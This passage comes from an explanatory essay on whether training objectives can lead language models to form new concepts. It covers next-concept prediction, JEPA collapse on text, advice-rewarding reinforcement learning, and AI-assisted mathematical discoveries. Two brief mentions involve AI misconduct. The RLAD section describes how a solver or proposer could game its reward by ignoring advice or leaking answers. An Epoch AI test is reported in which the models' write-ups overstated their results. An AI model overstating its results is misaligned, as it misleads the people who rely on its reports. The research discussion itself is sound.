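Eight further layers, called the concept module, receive the averages of the earlier runs and predict the next run's average. For each piece of that average, they assign a probability to every codebook entry, and the prediction is the probability-weighted average of the entries. If they put 75% on 1.8 and 25% on 0 for the first piece, and 50% each on −1 and 1.2 for the second, the prediction is (1.35, 0.1). The concept loss is the squared distance between the prediction and the true average, (2, 1), which is $(2-1.35)^2 + (1-0.1)^2$, or about 1.23.

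The program then feeds the prediction back to the token level. It adds the predicted unit for tokens 5 to 8 to the representations from which the last 16 layers predict those tokens. The concept module computed this unit from tokens 1 to 4 only, so no information leaks from the text that the model has to predict. All parts train together on

$$L = L_{\text{next token}} + \alpha L_{\text{concept}} + \beta L_{\text{codebook}}$$

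where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fixed weights. In the larger model, the gradient of the concept loss doesn't flow through the target, so a training step can't lower this loss by directly making the target easier. The next-token loss gives further protection against collapse, because a model with the same representation for every text would predict words badly. ConceptLM also passes its codebook entries through a small extra network to keep the codebook from collapsing.

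The concept loss compares the prediction with the unrounded average, and the model never has to choose a codebook entry. Rounding only determines which entries the codebook loss adjusts. The team avoided a hard choice because a gradient can't pass through it, and used the codebook to keep the module from predicting arbitrary vectors. The model therefore combines the "discrete concepts" into a continuous prediction rather than using them as words in a second vocabulary.

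### How much do the units improve the model?

Liu, Song and colleagues trained GPT-2 models of four sizes on 8 billion tokens each. They compared ConceptLM with ordinary GPT-2 and with a GPT-2 that has two extra layers, which give it about as many weights as ConceptLM. They also compared it with ContextLM, an earlier model that processes runs of tokens at a higher level but has no separate loss for predicting them. The table gives the perplexity ($e$ to the power of the loss) on web text, where lower is better.

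| Size | GPT-2 | Two more layers | ContextLM | ConceptLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 22.04 | 21.22 | 20.68 | 20.56 |
| 355 million | 17.97 | 17.67 | 17.03 | 16.81 |
| 774 million | 16.01 | 15.89 | 15.41 | 15.20 |
| 1.5 billion | 14.99 | 14.94 | 14.60 | 14.40 |

ConceptLM performs best at every size, even against a version of GPT-2 with the same number of weights. But ContextLM achieves 63–82% of ConceptLM's improvement over GPT-2 without an explicit concept target. At 774 million weights, both versions of GPT-2 averaged 42.8% on nine question-answering and reading tasks, ContextLM averaged 43.9% and ConceptLM 44.0%. So most of the benefit seems to come from processing text at two levels, and a smaller part from the loss for predicting concepts. Liu, Song and colleagues also added the method to the existing model Llama-3.1-8B and trained it on 9.6 billion more tokens. It then scored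 0.4 points higher on four benchmarks than the same model after ordinary training.

NCP-ArchPreview has 8.9 billion weights and was trained on 5.73 trillion tokens. It extends the design of OLMo-3-7B, an open language model, and used the same data. It reached OLMo-3-7B's final loss with 51.3% of the tokens. After the full run, it averaged 49.04% on 26 benchmark results, compared with 46.59% for OLMo-3-7B. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored 45.3% and OLMo-3-7B scored 39.3%. A second, much shorter stage of training reduced the average gain from 2.45 points to 0.59 and left the new model slightly worse at writing code.

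However, the concept module adds eight layers to OLMo-3-7B's 32, and larger models usually do better. The team therefore trained ordinary models with 34 and 40 layers for the first 200 billion tokens. The 34-layer model uses about as much computation as NCP-ArchPreview, whose concept module runs only once for every four tokens. The 40-layer model has about as many weights. NCP-ArchPreview had a clearly lower loss than the 34-layer model. Its loss was close to the 40-layer model's but no lower, although it needed 15% less computation. The comparison covers only the first 3.5% of the full run, so the ranking could have changed later.

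Some of the gain over OLMo-3-7B comes from additional connections in NCP-ArchPreview that let a layer draw on all earlier layers, rather than from predicting concepts. In a version with about a billion weights, these connections lowered the loss by 0.032. The most informative comparison used models based on OLMo-3-3B, all with the additional connections. Over the first 150 billion tokens, next-concept prediction lowered the average loss by 0.0098, or about 1% in perplexity, with almost the same computation. Multi-token prediction lowered it by 0.0065 and needed 16% more computation. Even in this comparison, the concept model had more layers, 19 against 16. For comparison, the final gap in loss between NCP-ArchPreview and OLMo-3-7B was 0.091.

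The concept loss seems to help in its own right, since adding it to a model that already had the concept module and the additional connections reduced the model's loss further. It is therefore a promising way to train a language model more efficiently, whether or not the units are concepts.

### Is a run of four tokens a concept?

The *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* evaluates the units by their effects on loss, benchmark scores and speed, but doesn't examine what they mean. The obvious way to find out would be to collect the runs of text that round to the same codebook entry and see what they have in common, which would be manageable with 4,096 entries.

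Two of its experiments show that the units carry useful information. In one, the team adapted the trained model to mathematics by changing only the codebooks and the parts that predict their entries, which together have about 17 million weights. The average score on two mathematics benchmarks rose by 4.3 points. It rose by 3.2 points with LoRA, a standard method for adapting a model by training few weights, using the same number of trained weights, and by 6.2 when the whole model was retrained. But the prediction parts contain about 97% of the 17 million weights, so the experiment provides little evidence about the entries themselves.

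In the other experiment, a small model drafted several tokens at a time and the large model checked them. When the small model also received the concept representation, the large model accepted 4.2% more tokens per round on average. The representation therefore helps predict the next few words, which is what the concept loss trains it to do. Information about common phrases or punctuation style could help in the same way.

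Another problem is that the boundaries between units depend on how many tokens came before. If every word is one token, the sentence about the borrowed ladder splits into "He lent me his", "ladder in March and", "has asked about it" and "twice". With "Yesterday" in front, it splits into "Yesterday he lent me", "his ladder in March", "and has asked about" and "it twice". Every boundary has moved, although the meaning has hardly changed. This makes the units unlike concepts, which one would expect to be reusable wherever their content appears.

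The averages come from the sixteenth layer, where each token's representation can already draw on all the earlier text. This weakens the case against fixed runs, because the unit for "has asked about it" could in principle encode the obligation to return the ladder. But the length of the run determines how far ahead the model has to predict. Four tokens is only about three words, which a model can often predict from grammar and common phrases, without much need for a concept like obligation.

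Other models learn where to put boundaries. The Byte Latent Transformer and H-Net group bytes (a byte is roughly one character) into patches whose length depends on the text, and DLCM does something similar with tokens. For instance, a new unit might begin wherever the next word becomes hard to predict. This could keep "his ladder" together in both sentences. But the Byte Latent Transformer and H-Net still learn by predicting the next byte, so their boundaries only have to help with that. A model could combine learned boundaries with a loss for predicting the next unit.

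Yuan (2026), in *Semantic Step Prediction*, offers some evidence that the choice of boundary matters. The experiment fine-tuned a language model with 1.5 billion weights on solutions to mathematics problems, with a marker between the steps of each solution. Besides the usual loss, it used one that encourages the model's representations at three successive points, $h_s$, $h_r$ and $h_t$, to lie on a straight line:

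$$1 - \cos(h_r - h_s,\; h_t - h_r)$$

To measure the effect, Yuan predicted the representation at each step by extending the line through the previous two. The error was 168 times smaller than for the original model when the three points were consecutive step boundaries, but only four times smaller with randomly chosen tokens. The comparison favours step boundaries because Yuan also measured the error there.

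More predictable steps didn't improve the answers. The model trained with the loss at step boundaries solved 73.0% of the GSM8K problems, the same share as after ordinary fine-tuning. The straightness of the path also didn't distinguish correct steps from wrong ones.

### Predicting one version of a text from another

In 2022, Yann LeCun proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which learns to predict the representation of one input from the representation of a related one. In I-JEPA, the image version, an encoder processes a picture with some regions hidden, and a predictor estimates the representations of the hidden regions. A second encoder, whose weights slowly follow those of the first, computes the targets from the complete picture. The network doesn't have to reproduce pixels, so it can ignore details such as the position of each blade of grass.

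LLM-JEPA applies this idea to pairs of texts with the same content, such as a description ("lines that contain a digit") and a piece of code that finds those lines. Pu, Fan and Lian (2026), in *ER-JEPA*, give its loss as

$$L = L_{\text{next token}} + \lambda\, d\big(\text{Pred}(\text{Enc}(\text{text})),\, \text{Enc}(\text{code})\big)$$

where Enc is the language model's representation of a text, Pred is the predictor, and $d$ is one minus the cosine between the two vectors. The second term is small when the model can predict the representation of the code from that of the description. What the two have in common is what the code does, so the pairs determine which concept the loss rewards. As with pairs of pictures that differ in one factor, someone has to find or make them. *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025), a survey, calls this the method's main limitation,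 because most text has no natural counterpart.

Where pairs exist, adding the JEPA term can help considerably. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (Dinh and Vo, 2026) cites a test in which a model had to write search patterns from descriptions. The model was right 57.3% of the time with the next-token loss alone, 70.4% with both terms, and 0% with only the JEPA term. The 0% result is weak evidence against the JEPA term, because without the next-token loss nothing trains the model to write search patterns. Probing the model's representations would have been a fairer test of what the JEPA term teaches by itself.

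Close agreement between the paired representations doesn't guarantee correct answers either. Pu and colleagues found that LLM-JEPA still made mistakes on descriptions whose representations had a cosine similarity of nearly 1 with those of the correct code, including some it had previously got right. They stored past training examples and trained on some of them again at each step, which raised accuracy from 68.8% to 83.7% for the same amount of computation, even though the paired representations agreed slightly less. A representation can capture the general content almost perfectly and still lack the detail that distinguishes a correct pattern from a wrong one.

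### Why the average of "hot" and "cold" causes trouble

The JEPA approach works on images without reconstructing any pixels. Dinh and Vo argue that its usual squared-error version is badly suited to learning from text without predicting words, because a hidden piece of text often has several very different possible contents.

Suppose a text reads "The soup was too ..." and the missing word is equally likely to be "hot" or "cold". The target encoder represents "hot" as (1,0) and "cold" as (−1,0). If the network predicts $(x, y)$, its expected squared error is

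$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(x-1)^2 + y^2\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(x+1)^2 + y^2\right] = x^2 + y^2 + 1$$

The best prediction is therefore (0,0), which represents neither word, and the error can't fall below 1. A language model with the usual loss avoids this problem because it can give each word a probability of 50%.

In general, the best prediction under squared error is the average of the possible targets, weighted by their probabilities. The remaining error is the variance of the targets around that average. Dinh and Vo prove a lower bound for it. If there are $m$ possible continuations, each has a probability of at least $\alpha$, and their representations are at least $\Delta$ apart, the variance is at least

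$$\frac{\alpha^2 m(m-1)}{2}\Delta^2$$

For two words with a probability of 0.5 each and a distance of 2, this gives $0.25 \times 1 \times 4 = 1$, which is the error in the soup example.

Changing the encoder can reduce this error, though improving the predictor can't. If the encoder moved "hot" to (0.1,0) and "cold" to (−0.1,0), the error would fall from 1 to 0.01, and if it gave both words the same representation, the error would be zero. I-JEPA's slowly changing target encoder slows this drift but doesn't prevent it, because the target encoder eventually follows the first one. The next-token loss can't be reduced this way, because "hot" and "cold" remain different words whatever their representations are.

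Merging the two words isn't always a mistake. If each representation had a third number, 1 for words about temperature and 0 for others, "hot" would be (1,0,1), "cold" would be (−1,0,1), and their average would be (0,0,1). The average loses the difference between hot and cold but still shows that the temperature was wrong. This is abstraction in the basic sense of keeping what several cases share. Dinh and Vo make a similar point about "The cat sat on the mat" and "The dog lay on the rug", which a network might usefully represent alike for some purposes. But the squared-error loss can't determine which distinctions are worth keeping. It favours dropping any distinction that is hard to predict, including the one you need to know whether to heat the soup or let it cool.

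Next-concept prediction also uses squared error, so its best prediction is an average too, but it has the next-token loss to keep "hot" and "cold" apart. The codebook may also help. With 128 entries in a space of 128 dimensions, normally no two different mixtures of entries give the same point, so later layers could work out from a prediction halfway between the entries for "hot" and "cold" that both are possible. They couldn't always tell which entry in one piece belongs with which entry in another, because the model predicts each piece separately.

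### Matched tests on images and text

To test their explanation, Dinh and Vo trained I-JEPA on 100,000 images and a text version, T-JEPA, on 100,000 sentences. They hid one to five short spans in each sentence, and T-JEPA had to predict the representations of the hidden words. Both networks trained for 15 passes through the data with similar settings, and neither was trained to predict the words or pixels themselves.

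I-JEPA trained smoothly. T-JEPA seemed stable at first, but at step 9,340 its error on new sentences jumped, and afterwards it represented nearly all of them by vectors pointing in the same direction. Before this collapse, a measure of how well the context identified the hidden content had already stopped rising for text, though it kept rising for images. This order fits the view that ambiguity preceded the collapse.

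In a separate comparison with 3 million sentences, Dinh and Vo froze each trained network and used its representations for other tasks. T-JEPA classified film reviews as positive or negative with 50.0% accuracy, which is chance level. BERT, trained on the same sentences to predict hidden words, reached 81.9%. A method called BYOL, which predicts the representation of one damaged copy of a sentence from that of another, scored 50.2% when words were hidden and 61.8% when they were replaced. Replacement leaves no gaps to fill, so this difference also suggests that ambiguity is the cause.

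Other parts of the evidence are weaker. Dinh and Vo estimated that at step 9,340 the targets for text were about twice as variable as those for images. But for text they filled the gap with different words, while for images they only added noise to the same picture, which doesn't measure uncertainty about what a hidden region contains, such as whether a dog's head faces left or right. The image network's representations weren't very rich either. By a standard measure, they varied in the equivalent of fewer than five of their 1,280 dimensions, hardly more than T-JEPA's did before the collapse.

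Five more runs on new samples of text also ended in collapse. But in these runs, the representations pointed in nearly the same direction for most of the training and used very few dimensions from the start, so it is less clear that ambiguity was harmful before the representations degenerated.

The experiments also used very little data compared with the trillions of tokens behind a modern language model, and Dinh and Vo didn't try to find the best settings for text. But according to *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation*, data2vec, a 2022 method that predicts representations of hidden content, was competitive on language as well as on images and speech, without explicitly predicting tokens. Dinh and Vo mention data2vec as a forerunner but don't include it in their comparison. They show mathematically that squared error leads to averaging, and experimentally that one direct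 transfer of I-JEPA to text fails. These results don't establish that every latent objective for text also needs word prediction.

### Keeping several continuations apart

Combining latent prediction with word prediction is the simplest remedy, but it may not produce better concepts. Boukhari (2026), in *Predict and Reconstruct*, trained one text encoder on both tasks and another only on predicting hidden words. The combined training spread the representations more evenly and removed some information about exact words, since a probe for those words was 66% accurate on film reviews instead of 75%. But the representations didn't capture the reviews' meaning any better. A classifier for whether a review was positive was 67.6% accurate with combined training and 68.7% without it. Both encoders were small and trained only briefly, on Wikipedia, so larger ones might behave differently.

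Another option is SIGReg, a method that prevents collapse directly by penalising representations whose overall distribution differs from a normal distribution with equal spread in every direction. This rules out giving every text the same vector. It doesn't resolve the ambiguity about the soup, because "hot" and "cold" would still have different vectors and the best prediction would still lie between them. Dinh and Vo expect that T-JEPA with this penalty would avoid collapse and still transfer poorly to other tasks, but they haven't tested it.

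They suggest several other objectives. A network could predict a probability distribution over representations, or a few separate points with a probability for each, so that "hot" and "cold" both remain possible. The Large Concept Model's diffusion process takes the first approach with sentences. A contrastive loss would instead reward the network for picking the true continuation from a set of alternatives, which penalises giving them all the same representation.

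The remaining suggestion is to predict meaning, because the possible continuations agree more often in meaning than in wording. In the soup example, the target could be the speaker's dissatisfaction with the temperature, which is the same for "hot" and "cold". This comes closest to training on concepts, but it needs a target encoder that already ignores the difference between the two words when it doesn't matter and keeps it when it does.

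## Could a training signal produce concepts that nobody has yet named?

To produce a new concept, a training signal would have to favour it without describing it in advance. One way is to give an idea a high score if a model solves more problems with it than without it. Reinforcement learning suits this because it needs only a score for each output, not a correct output to imitate.

### Rewarding advice that helps

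*RLAD* (Qu, Singh and colleagues, 2025) trains two language models together on mathematics problems. One, the proposer, reads a problem and writes an "abstraction", a short piece of advice in ordinary language. The other, the solver, reads the problem and the advice and looks for the answer. For a problem about sets of divisors of 2025 whose least common multiple is 2025, the advice is to write each divisor as a list of exponents. Since $2025 = 3^4 \cdot 5^2$, the divisor $45 = 3^2 \cdot 5$ becomes (2,1). A set has a least common multiple of 2025 if its highest first exponent is 4 and its highest second exponent is 2.

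The training works as follows:

1. A stronger model, o4-mini, reads several attempts at each training problem and sums up what helped or went wrong. The researchers throw out summaries that give away the answer or don't raise another model's success rate. They train the proposer to imitate the rest.
2. The proposer writes new advice for each problem, and the solver makes several attempts with it.
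3. The proposer's reward is the share of these attempts that are correct. If the solver succeeds in six of eight attempts with one piece of advice and three of eight with another, the rewards are 0.75 and 0.375.
4. The solver gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer with advice, and 0 for any answer without advice.

Without the rule in step 4, the solver could earn the same reward while ignoring the advice. The proposer could also cheat by solving the problem and passing on the answer, so another model checks the advice for answers.

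The solver started as Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model. The table compares its percentage accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems with results from DAPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning.

| Training and test | AIME 2025 | DeepScaleR Hard | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO, no advice | 37.9 | 21.7 | 86.4 |
| RLAD, no advice | 38.0 | 23.5 | 87.3 |
| RLAD, with advice | 42.5 | 24.8 | 88.4 |

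The paper's introduction mentions an average improvement of 44% over DAPO on AIME 2025, but the improvement calculated from these scores is 12%. Counting only the best of four pieces of advice for each problem raises it to 27%, but a user couldn't pick the best one without knowing the answer.

The advice also helped more than extra attempts did. With 16 attempts for each of 16 pieces of advice, the RLAD models found a correct answer to 71% of the AIME problems, compared with 65% for the DAPO model with 256 attempts. The advice also raised o4-mini's accuracy from 80.4% to 85.8%. The proposer had originally learned from o4-mini how to give advice, which makes this gain less surprising.

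### Rewarding a known abstraction

Two related methods leave less open. Gao, Bosselut and colleagues (2025), in *AbstRaL*, train models to restate school arithmetic problems in symbols. If Li is 12 and Jung is two years older, a larger model replaces the numbers with "in0" and "in1". The trained model then has to reason its way to the formula "out0 = in0 + in1", and an equation solver puts the numbers back. The model gets a reward if the final answer is correct, and another for writing a formula close to the known correct one:

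$$r = r_{\max}\left(1 - \frac{\text{edit distance}}{\text{length of the longer formula}}\right)$$

The formula for Jung's age has five symbols, so a model that writes a minus instead of the plus still gets 80% of this reward.

The method makes models harder to distract. When the testers added an irrelevant fact to each problem, a model with half a billion weights solved 36.5% of the problems with the method and 22.7% when it reasoned in the usual way from worked examples. A stronger model with 7 billion weights improved from 76.3% to 82.3% on these problems, but fell from 91.8% to 89.2% on the original ones. When Gao and colleagues removed the reward for closeness, the small model lost much of its gain on problems with changed names and numbers, so the method depends heavily on someone already having the right formula.

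*AR²* (Yeh, Lee and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to identify the programming problem underlying a story. A teacher model rewrites a plain problem as an elaborate story, and a student model has to solve the new version. The teacher earns rewards for keeping the problem equivalent, changing the wording and making the student fail. The student earns rewards for code that compiles and passes the original problem's tests.

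The student improved slightly more than with ordinary reinforcement learning. It scored 20.3% instead of 19.1% on AtCoder competition problems, and the differences on two other benchmarks were below one point. The method also relies on a language model to judge whether two problems are equivalent, and that judgement can be wrong. In the paper's example, the original problem is to count the stretches of a list that contain exactly $k$ different numbers. In the rewritten version, each element is a node linked to its neighbours, and the task is to count the connected groups of exactly $k$ nodes. For the list 1, 2, 1 and $k = 2$, the original answer is 3, because the whole list also counts, but the answer to the rewritten version, read literally, is 2.

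### Does the gain lie in the advice or in the network?

None of the three papers measures representations, but the scores are partial evidence. On AIME 2025, RLAD beat DAPO by 4.5 points with advice and by only 0.1 points without it, so nearly all of the gain came from the written advice. On the other two sets, the gain with advice was much smaller, and about half of it remained without advice. Qu and colleagues also tried to train a single model to propose and use advice, but it soon lost the ability to propose it.

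AbstRaL provides better evidence of a lasting change in the network. The 7-billion-weight model's score on BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, rose from 43.7% to 54.8%, although it had trained only on school arithmetic. But it may have learned a useful habit, such as listing the sub-questions before answering them, rather than more abstract representations. Computing abstraction scores before and after training would help distinguish these two possibilities.

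Of the three methods, only RLAD could reward a concept that nobody has named, because its reward doesn't depend on what the advice is. But the proposer writes each piece of advice for one problem, and nothing rewards advice that works for many. The advice about exponents is already a standard technique in number theory. A better signal for new concepts might be the average success of one piece of advice across problems from several fields. Even then, the proposer would have to come up with the concept by chance before the program could reward it, and would have to explain it in words the solver already understands.

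### Why fitting the data may not lead to a new theory

Training a network to predict or compress data doesn't require anyone to name the new concept first. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) argues that these training signals would still not have led to general relativity, Einstein's theory that gravity is the curvature of space and time. The paper's reason is that Newton's theory already fitted the observations almost perfectly when Einstein began work on gravity in 1907. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that an object's weight is proportional to its resistance to acceleration, as Newton had assumed.

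The one known anomaly was in the orbit of Mercury, whose closest point to the Sun shifts by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts. Mercury goes round the Sun about 415 times in a century, or 538 million arcseconds, so the error is about one part in 12 million. A network that predicted planetary motion this well would have very little error left to learn from.

A tiny error can still matter if it is consistent, and this one was. But there was a cheaper way to remove it. Astronomers supposed that an undiscovered planet, Vulcan, was pulling on Mercury. They had good reason to try this, since they had found Neptune by explaining an anomaly in the orbit of Uranus in the same way. In terms of compression, the best theory has the smallest total of

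$$\text{length of the theory} + \text{length of the data, given the theory}$$

Positing the planet Vulcan adds only a mass and an orbit to Newton's theory, while general relativity replaces the theory's whole framework. Zahavy therefore expects a system that compresses data to prefer Vulcan.

With today's data, such a system should select general relativity. The theory gives the 43 arcseconds without any parameter fitted to Mercury's orbit, and it predicts the bending of starlight and the behaviour of satellite clocks. But most of this evidence came after the theory. Zahavy also points out that the final theory looks simple only in retrospect. In 1913 Einstein had ten complicated equations that failed to explain Mercury's orbit. A learner that accepts only immediate improvements would have abandoned the theory at that stage.

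Zahavy thinks current models could do much of the rest. They could notice that Maxwell's equations, which give light a constant speed, conflict with Newton's absolute time. Given Einstein's principles, they could plausibly derive his equations. But Zahavy thinks they couldn't come up with the principle that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, which Einstein reached by imagining someone falling from a roof. He calls this step abduction, the philosopher Charles Peirce's term for inferring a hypothesis that would explain a surprising result. He thinks language models can't take this step because they have no physical experience to draw on, so he recommends simulated worlds in which a model can act.

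The point about Newton's small error applies to a network that learns physics by gradient descent on planetary data. The training loss doesn't limit a trained language model's reasoning in this way. When working on a physics problem, the model can write down a theory that fits worse than the old one, develop it for many pages, and return to it later. Zahavy therefore needs the further claim about physical experience to show that such a model couldn't find general relativity.

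### Is physical experience necessary?

Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, offer Max Planck as a counterexample. In 1900 Planck proposed that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in units of $E = h\nu$, where $\nu$ is the frequency and $h$ a new constant. He did not need to imagine falling or pushing to reach this idea. In their account, he made the proposal because classical physics predicted an infinite amount of radiation, which was too absurd to accept.

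That history is doubtful. Planck first found a formula to fit new infrared measurements, which disagreed with the accepted law. Two months later, he introduced the units of energy to derive that formula. The prediction of infinite energy became important in the debate only afterwards. The correct history is still evidence against the claim that physical experience is necessary, but it also weakens Zahavy's argument about prediction, because a poor fit to data did lead to a new concept.

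Balani and Panda also describe a reply by Zheng-Xin, who notes that Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations largely by deduction. Feynman started from quantum theory and treated gravity as the effect of a massless particle. But this approach requires quantum field theory, which didn't exist in 1907, and Feynman knew which equations to aim for.

Farmer (2026), in *Abduction Without a Body?*, argues more narrowly that a machine without a body can recognise two separately developed structures as the same. The evidence is a single episode. Given a figure from a paper on gravitational waves, a model proposed that the mathematics was equivalent to a method astronomers use to map mass from distorted images of galaxies, and then verified this. If the account is right, the model found a connection between fields that share little vocabulary. Both structures already existed, and Farmer doesn't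 claim that models can do this in general.

*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato, 2026) tested whether models can give up an obvious answer. In the simplest puzzle, an unknown set B links set A to set C, each of which has one element. The obvious answer is that B has one element too. The puzzle then adds two rules: B may have at most three elements, and there is an operation that moves some elements of B, restores their positions when repeated, and leaves the links to A and C intact. The element linked to A therefore has to stay where it is, and the operation needs two more elements to swap, so B has exactly three.

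In puzzles of this kind, three commercial models gave the obvious answer in 106 of 108 trials when they weren't given the rules. When they were, they gave the correct answer in 159 of 162 trials. Two older open models, which answer without reasoning first, also abandoned the obvious answer when given the rules, but almost always broke some other rule. So a model can invent elements that the data don't contain when it is told what those elements have to do. Shi and colleagues note that they supplied the rules and the form of the answer, while Einstein had to work out what conditions the new theory should satisfy.

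### Concepts taken from the data

More generally, the researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen thinks that a language model has a fixed stock of concepts, mostly present in its training data, and understands many of them only in part. One reason is that people learn to speak, and some go on to invent new concepts, after reading or hearing a tiny fraction of the text that a model needs. Models may lack whatever enables people to do both. If so, good performance on familiar tasks is weak evidence that a model can form new concepts, because it may have taken the necessary ones from the text. Benson-Tilsen would be very surprised if a system soon matched current models after training on a thousandth of the human data.

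Some people reply that one should count the tasks a model can do and not worry about concepts. Others think that training can already produce any concept. Still others accept Benson-Tilsen's description but think it doesn't matter much, because combinations of existing concepts will be enough for AI to do research on better AI.

The word "fixed" seems too strong for models that are still training. In the game with nonsense words, ordinary next-token training made models represent two hidden sets of rules more abstractly, although those rules have no name in any text. But the hidden concept had only two values, and the researchers designed the game to depend on it.

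*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) uses a statistical argument to suggest that even a model limited to old concepts should sometimes make discoveries. The argument starts from the Good–Turing estimate, which uses the number of statements that occur exactly once in a sample to estimate what share of further statements will be new. If 200 of 1,000 statements occur once, about 20% of further statements will be new. A model whose probabilities match the data must therefore give a total probability of about 20% to statements it has never seen.

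In an earlier theory by Kalai and Vempala, practically all of this probability goes to falsehoods, which would explain why language models make things up. The new paper adds a small frontier of conjectures that the data make more likely than noise but don't settle. If a quarter of these conjectures are true, and the model can't distinguish them from the false ones, it will produce three falsehoods for every discovery. Training that discouraged all unsupported statements would then remove the discoveries along with the errors. However, the theory is about statements, and a statement such as "this drug treats that disease" can be a true and important discovery without containing a new concept.

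### Models trained only on old text

It is hard to tell whether a current model invented an idea or read about it. One solution is to train a model only on text from before the idea existed. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a language model with 13 billion weights, trained on English text published before 1931. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, the 260 billion training tokens came from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions, and no larger model of this kind existed at the time.

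The training cutoff determines which discoveries one can test a model on. Talkie's training text could include general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915, but not Alan Turing's 1936 definition of a computing machine. Michael Hla has trained another model on text from before 1900, which excludes both relativity and Planck's units of energy but leaves even less text to learn from.

These tests work only if no later knowledge reaches the model. A scanned book may be a reprint with a modern preface, and a library may have catalogued a later edition under the original date. The chat version of Talkie may also have picked up later knowledge in training. According to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, the model's download page, its makers took its conversation examples from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias, but then trained it further using a language model to judge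 its answers. If the judge was a modern model, it could have favoured answers that fit modern knowledge. The person writing the prompt can also leak information. For example, asking what someone would feel in a falling lift gives the model a large part of Einstein's insight.

Levine and colleagues measured the probability that the model assigns to short descriptions of historical events. In a passage reproduced in Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts*, they report that this probability falls for events after the cutoff, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levels off. This suggests that the model was trained on little modern history. The test is a poor check for the leaks that matter most here, though, because a single leaked article on computing machines would hardly change an average over thousands of events.

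When asked about the future, Talkie predicts that a second world war is unlikely and describes 2026 as a world of steamships, railways and penny novels. It extrapolates from its training data, as most educated people in 1930 would have extrapolated from what they knew. These predictions are little evidence of whether it could find a new concept if given a scientific problem and a lot of time.

Such a model could fail on a problem of that kind simply because it is weak. NCP-ArchPreview, a smaller model, trained on 22 times as many tokens as Talkie. Talkie's makers have therefore also trained a twin on modern text, with the same design and the same amount of computation. If the twin does no better on reasoning problems that require no modern knowledge, the old text isn't what limits Talkie's reasoning. The comparison can't show what a much larger model would do with the same old text, and there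 may not be enough text from before 1931 to train one.

### A new concept or only a new result?

The strongest models now produce original research, which is more direct evidence, but judging whether it contains new concepts requires a criterion. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (Gangloff, 2026) suggests that a new concept is typically short and makes it possible to prove things that nobody could prove before, while a new counterexample is typically long and specific to one question. By 1824, for example, Niels Abel had shown that no general formula with roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois then explained which of these equations do have such solutions by looking at a group of rearrangements of each equation's solutions. Unlike Abel's theorem, which is a result, the group is a concept,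 and mathematicians have used it ever since for problems that have nothing to do with equations.

Gangloff argues that AI systems have mostly found examples of a kind of object that the problem already specified, and that more search won't lead them to a new kind. The argument assumes that the models recombine moves they have learned, which Gangloff calls a conjecture. A system would refute that conjecture if it proposed a new kind of object whose consequences later vindicated it.

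The Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, was that a function made of polynomials can always be undone by another such function if a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant. For example, the function that turns $(x, y)$ into $(x + y^2,\, y)$ is undone by the one that turns $(x, y)$ into $(x - y^2,\, y)$. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

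The counterexample is a new and important result, but it isn't a new kind of object, because the conjecture already defined what a counterexample would be. Brute force would probably have failed, so something must have guided the search, and that could have been a new idea or a clever use of known ones. If mathematicians extract a general method from the counterexample and use it on other problems, that method could arguably be called a concept.

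The answer is less settled for the problem of finding a network's minimum spanning tree. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm that solves it without random choices, in time proportional to the network's size. Researchers had looked for such an algorithm for decades. Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that the three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". They verified, simplified and clarified the work themselves.

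An algorithm has to work for every network, so finding one is less like finding a single example. Earlier work on the same problem also produced a genuine concept, the soft heap, which stores items and saves time by allowing some of them to be out of order. Bernard Chazelle used it in 2000 to come very close to the same speed. It is short to describe and also helps with other tasks, such as finding the median of a list. The AI's ideas may include something comparable, but by Gangloff's criterion that depends on whether other researchers reuse them, and it is too early to tell because the algorithm is less than two weeks old.

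If the ideas do include a new concept, the model may have worked it out in writing, while its weights stayed fixed, rather than learned it through gradient descent. The concept would then enter a network's weights when a later model trains on the published paper. In that case, next-token prediction would only have to train a model that can reason its way to new concepts, and then train later models on those concepts.

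*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports a less successful attempt. Researchers asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and that the models had never seen. The test is similar to one on old text, but with a cutoff of months instead of a century. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated these results. Neither model produced an identifiable new concept.

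The low scores don't show that a missing concept was the obstacle. Two newer models had already been exposed to descriptions of the human method. They did better but still didn't fully solve the task, so a good part of the difficulty must be in getting a known idea to work.

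## How can one test whether a model has formed a concept?

Researchers need a test of whether a model has formed a concept so that they can compare versions of a training method and keep the ones that work. Without such a test, it's hard even to choose between two runs of the same method. Disentanglement scores can't be used as the test for text, because they require a list of the true factors.

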